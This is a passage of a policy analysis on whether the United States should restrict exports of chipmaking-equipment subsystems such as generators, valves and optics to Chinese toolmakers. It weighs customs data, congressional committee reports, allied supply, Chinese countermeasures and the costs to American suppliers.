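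Estimates of China's chipmaking equipment imports based on customs data depend on what is counted. Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) found that China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. The American share fell from 23 per cent in 2016 to 9 per cent in 2025, or about $4.6 billion. A Nikkei Asia analysis, republished in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, also used Chinese customs data for 2025 but put direct imports from the United States at about $2 billion, presumably because it included different customs codes.

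Chinese customs statistics have a separate line for parts of chipmaking machines, which *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* lists among the ten largest categories of equipment imports in 2023. But this line is a poor guide to what Chinese toolmakers buy, since it also includes spares for foreign machines already in Chinese factories. It also misses many subsystems, because customs rules generally group vacuum pumps and valves with the pumps and valves used in other industries.

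The most detailed sales figures come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report published in October 2025 by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee spent 11 months collecting information from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, covering their financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It showed each company the findings that concerned it and took some of their comments into account. It assumed that the companies' figures were accurate and did not look for illegal sales.

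The five toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, which was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue. Five Chinese chipmakers on US restricted lists, including SMIC's Beijing company and the memory maker YMTC, were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of each toolmaker.

These figures are good evidence that Chinese chip factories depend on foreign machines, and so presumably on spare parts for them. They are much weaker evidence about Chinese toolmakers, because the committee surveyed companies that buy subsystems for their own machines, not suppliers such as VAT or Advanced Energy, which could have told it what they sell to Naura. The committee recommended restricting components important for building chipmaking equipment, but it wanted BIS to ask the industry which components those are.

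The same committee published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) on 16 April, six days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act. Its summary is mostly about AI chips, which it says China obtains both legally and through smuggling. It also says China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite the restrictions, and recommends passing the MATCH Act. The summary gives no figures for subsystems.

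China's imports also include goods that factories haven't used yet. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from late 2024, reports that the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, expected Chinese purchases to fall. Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" the machines and spare parts they had already bought. A Lam Research executive described similar stockpiling. None of them said how many parts were in storage, but a ban would have little effect in its first year on a factory with two years' supply of generators. Record imports may therefore overstate how much China depends on new deliveries.

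The evidence that China depends on foreign parts is better for the parts that are hardest to make. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (March 2026) mentions reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen built an extreme ultraviolet machine using parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. Engineers would be unlikely to do this if they could get equivalent parts in China. The Select Committee says Chinese toolmakers lack optics as good as Zeiss's and have had to look for less efficient alternatives. But we can infer little from this about flow controllers or vacuum valves, which are much easier to make.

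### Whether Chinese suppliers can replace the parts

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown a lot, although estimates of it vary. The most recent estimate is from Deutsche Bank, as cited by Reuters and the Weiss Ratings investment newsletter *China's Chip Industry Gets a Boost from U.S. Trade Limits*.

| Source | Year | Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market |
|---|---|---|
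| CSIS, late 2024 | 2023 | 9.6% |
| Bernstein, cited by CSIS | About 2023 | 15% |
| House Select Committee | 2023 | 14% |
| CSIS, March 2026 | 2024 | 25% |
| CSIS, March 2026 | 2025 | 35% |
| Deutsche Bank, cited by Weiss Ratings | 2026 (forecast) | 25–30% for four companies |

The estimates in the table define the market differently, so differences between them don't necessarily reflect a trend. Even so, the Chinese share has probably risen a lot since 2023. According to CSIS's 2026 article, it has reached 40 per cent in etching and deposition, and the gains probably come mostly from equipment for older chips.

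The figures in the table don't measure dependence on imported subsystems. If Naura replaces Tokyo Electron as a factory's supplier but uses Japanese flow controllers and Swiss valves in its machines, the domestic share of tools rises while China still needs foreign parts. As China's equipment industry grows, it could import more subsystems. Supporters of component controls can therefore accept all the figures and still argue that China depends on foreign parts.

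Chinese toolmakers' results are hard for supporters of parts controls to explain. Because Naura is on the Entity List, American suppliers needed a licence throughout 2025 to sell it any parts. Yet all the major Chinese toolmakers had record revenue that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Naura had revenue of 27.14 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020. AMEC, which BIS left off the list, increased its revenue by 36.6 per cent to 12.4 billion yuan in 2025.

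Naura's sales should have suffered if losing American parts had crippled it, but it may have been using up stocks of those parts or buying from Japan and Europe instead. Revenue also doesn't measure whether its machines became less reliable. Naura's gross margin fell by 2.8 percentage points and AMEC's by 1.9. More expensive substitute parts might explain some of Naura's larger fall, but Tom's Hardware attributes the decline across the industry to price competition. Naura also makes equipment for batteries and solar cells, which makes its margin harder to compare with AMEC's.

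McGuire answers that these machines, including their pumps, generators and gas systems, are uniquely hard to copy. A Chinese factory that used only Chinese equipment could probably produce nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a technology from 2004. That estimate describes a whole production line, which is limited by its weakest machine, and for China that is the lithography scanner. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 analysis based partly on conversations with people in government and industry, Chinese etch and deposition tools are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, but they may process fewer wafers per hour, and China couldn't build enough of them quickly.

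The same article says spare parts would probably be China's greatest difficulty if foreign toolmakers had to stop servicing their machines. Its main example is the laser in a deep ultraviolet lithography machine, which wears out and needs replacing. The usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan, but the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute. Some companies also make and sell unauthorized copies of parts from leaked designs. ChinaTalk doesn't say how well these copies work. A copy that fits the machine may still not be good enough, because even a slightly impure ring in an etch chamber, for example, can contaminate wafers.

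China therefore has better prospects of making some parts than others. It looks years away from making optics of Zeiss's quality. Stainless-steel valves look achievable sooner, with generators somewhere in between.

### Whether other countries would supply them

A Chinese toolmaker that can't buy an American generator can buy one from a company in an allied country instead of waiting for a Chinese one. McGuire notes that toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing subsystems from several suppliers, and calls it "a significant loophole" that Japanese and other allied companies can sell to China. This loophole is also the best argument against the United States restricting parts without its allies, since even the American generator makers have a German competitor.

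Sales of complete machines provide some evidence of what happens when only American companies face restrictions. Citing the Select Committee's data, McGuire says that between 2022 and 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American companies were restricted from supplying, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 per cent. Some of the increase may have come from Washington restricting more customers, because sales to an existing customer start to count once that customer is restricted. Still, non-American makers of parts such as generators would probably behave as ASML and Tokyo Electron did.

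Ball calls the current arrangement the "worst of both worlds" because American companies lose business while China still gets similar machines. This criticism is fair for sales to restricted factories, but less so for the most advanced tools, whose export US allies also largely restrict.

The fall in China's direct equipment imports from the United States is weaker evidence than it seems that China has changed suppliers, because American toolmakers also have factories in Singapore and Malaysia. In the Nikkei Asia analysis, China's imports of equipment from Singapore rose by more than 17 per cent in 2025 to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. TrendForce notes that the three largest American toolmakers had revenue of nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, far more than one would expect from customs data, which record the place of shipment.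 That revenue also includes services, which customs data leave out.

McGuire and the Select Committee want the US to use the foreign direct product rule if allies refuse to act. McGuire wants BIS to suspend the exclusions for the 33 allied countries and apply the Footnote 5 rule to every Chinese toolmaker, saying this "would block them from receiving allied components". But that rule covers only listed equipment and parts, so Naura could still buy standard Swiss valves and German EAR99 generators. To stop those sales, BIS would also have to widen the list of goods. Allies would resist that step most, because it would bring ordinary industrial products under US law.

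There is some evidence that companies obey these extraterritorial rules. American toolmakers sold less to restricted Chinese factories in the three months after the December 2024 rules, and McGuire sees this as a sign that the rules work. But the Select Committee found that sales by non-American toolmakers also fell slightly in early 2025, even though the rules exempted most of their exports from Japan and the Netherlands. Both declines could be partly because customers already had too many machines.

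A ban by one country could still work for a subsystem that only its companies make. McGuire says ASML's and Tokyo Electron's advanced machines contain some American components of this kind. In a bipartisan letter to the secretaries of state and commerce, reported by India Weekly in 2026, senior House members asked for countrywide controls on the equipment and subcomponents "that China cannot produce indigenously". Limiting controls to these items would leave out standard valves and save a good deal of paperwork. But a part that China can't make may still have suppliers in several allied countries, so a ban by only one of them wouldn't necessarily hurt China.

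### Do US rules drive out American parts?

Critics say export controls encourage customers to "design out" American technology. A Chinese chipmaker may replace American machines, or a foreign toolmaker such as Tokyo Electron may replace American parts in its own machines. There is much better evidence that Chinese chipmakers are doing this than that foreign toolmakers are.

The best-documented example is YMTC. According to Nikkei Asia reporting recounted in CSIS's 2024 paper, the company began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time, and YMTC formed several new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it had seen ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, lose access to American chips in 2018 and was reacting to that.

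YMTC's campaign partly supports the critics, because fear of American controls changed what a large company bought. But the campaign began years before the current rules, which suggests that leaving generators and valves unrestricted now wouldn't win back Chinese trust.

Another CSIS study, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argues that broad American restrictions have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American machines. Toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were growing, but significantly more slowly than they would have without these efforts. The toolmakers are in a good position to know, but they would benefit from looser rules, and nobody can observe the sales they would otherwise have made.

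For foreign toolmakers, the argument rests more on incentives. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who formerly ran export controls at the Commerce Department, warned in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* that uncertainty about US rules gives foreign customers a reason to remove even harmless American parts. This is a prediction, as were the similar warnings BIS received about its October 2022 rule. Confirming it would require something like a supplier's record of a lost contract and evidence that export rules were the reason. Toolmakers rarely announce why they change suppliers, so a lack of published cases would be weak evidence against it.

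A toolmaker's incentive to replace American parts also depends on which US rule it wants to avoid. McGuire argues that it is nearly impossible to design a tool around the chip-based rules, and replacing an American generator with a German one does little to avoid them. But the replacement would help a lot if the US barred American companies from supplying generators for tools bound for China, as the MATCH Act would allow. The act could therefore strengthen the incentive that its supporters say is weak.

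Changing suppliers takes a toolmaker time and money, and its customers may have to requalify the machine. The toolmaker may therefore keep the American part in its current model and switch suppliers for the next one. If so, American suppliers would lose the business gradually, and sales figures from the first year or two of a new rule would understate the harm the rule does to them.

### Countermeasures that affect parts suppliers

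China has responded with its own export controls, and some of the controlled materials go into subsystems. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* (2026) lists the main measures. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 but kept its licensing requirements. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and later suspended part of those restrictions.

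Makers of etch tool parts use yttrium compounds to coat chamber walls and other surfaces that face the plasma. Dysprosium and terbium help magnets in some motors and pumps keep their strength at high temperatures. A Japanese supplier could therefore lose materials because of an American rule that it did not support. It might hold larger stocks or find another source, but this would be harder for a small company that makes one kind of coated ring than for Tokyo Electron.

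A newer Chinese measure, Order No. 834 on the security of industrial supply chains, puts more direct pressure on companies. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it on 7 April 2026. According to The Next Web, the order authorises legal action against companies the government considers harmful to China's supply chains, and more than 15 agencies monitor the new system. A Swiss valve maker with a warehouse in Shanghai could face action in China if it stopped supplying Naura to comply with a US rule, and a US penalty if it kept supplying it. A company that sells only from Zurich could still lose its Chinese customers, but it has less else at risk in China.

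The Chinese government has also told chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The Next Web reports that this threatens an estimated $18 billion a year in American equipment sales. The effect on subsystem makers is less clear, because the requirement applies to equipment rather than the parts inside it. If a factory buys a Naura tool instead of a Lam tool, Lam's generator supplier loses a sale, but a German company may sell a generator to Naura. Some foreign parts makers could therefore benefit from the policy, at least until Chinese toolmakers find domestic suppliers.

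### Whether the delay justifies the cost

There is a fairly strong case that export controls as a whole have slowed China's chipmaking. McGuire says that China's best logic factories were two generations behind the industry leaders in 2019 and three behind in 2025, and that they could not make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale. The Next Web reports that SMIC has since begun pilot production at 5 nanometres, though yields are still low. Much of the delay probably comes from the ban on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. No comparable estimate isolates the effect of restricting parts.

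It would be very hard to estimate how many chips China failed to make because a toolmaker had trouble getting valves, since analysts disagree even about total output. The Select Committee cites figures for Huawei's production of AI chips in 2025 that range from 200,000 to 800,000.

BIS has also approved many exceptions to the restrictions on machines. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates, and BIS approved 110 and denied 22. Supporters of the controls can fairly blame disappointing results on the government's failure to apply them fully. But for the same reason, past results are a poor guide to what a strict ban on parts would achieve. The Select Committee predicts that China's advanced chip production "would grind to a halt" without the five toolmakers' sales, which goes well beyond what its sales data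 support.

The cost to American companies is also disputed. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole*, written about two years into the controls, called the harm to American equipment suppliers exaggerated and said the companies were "thriving". CSIS's 2024 figures support this up to that point, since the revenue of the three largest American toolmakers had grown faster in China than elsewhere every year since 2016. But customers who buy early to avoid future rules will buy less later. Lam Research earned 43 per cent of its revenue in China in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year and expected the share to fall below 30 per cent during 2026. These toolmakers have customers around the world, whereas a subsystem supplier that designed a product with a Chinese toolmaker may have nobody else to sell it to.

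Sources disagree most about whether the restrictions speed up China's own industry. CSIS's 2026 article argues that they have persuaded Chinese companies to buy Chinese equipment, which decades of Chinese industrial policy had failed to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also finds that the controls have accelerated China's push to make its own equipment. CSIS's 2024 paper is more sceptical, noting that in 2015 China had already set targets for replacing foreign equipment, and that it came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without any American controls. Research spending by Chinese toolmakers was also growing very quickly before 2022, and somewhat more slowly afterwards.

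CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), which supports the MATCH Act, replies that selling to China speeds up its industry too, because Chinese engineers learn from foreign machines and the people who service them. This argument is persuasive for complete machines, which toolmakers install and maintain on site, but less so for a generator shipped as a sealed unit, though a Chinese competitor could still take it apart.

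The Select Committee's argument about customers creates a problem for its own recommendation on parts. It says Chinese toolmakers can't succeed without many customers who use their machines and report what goes wrong. Fewer foreign machines for China would mean fewer Chinese chip factories, and so fewer customers for Chinese toolmakers. But parts makers also need customers and feedback, and their customers are the toolmakers. As long as Naura can buy an excellent Swiss valve, it has little commercial reason to help a Chinese company improve a worse one. A ban would give it that reason. If the part is a standard valve, the benefit to the Chinese supplier could easily outlast the delay to Naura, but for optics that Chinese companies might take ten years to match, the delay could well justify a ban, provided that Germany and Japan took part.
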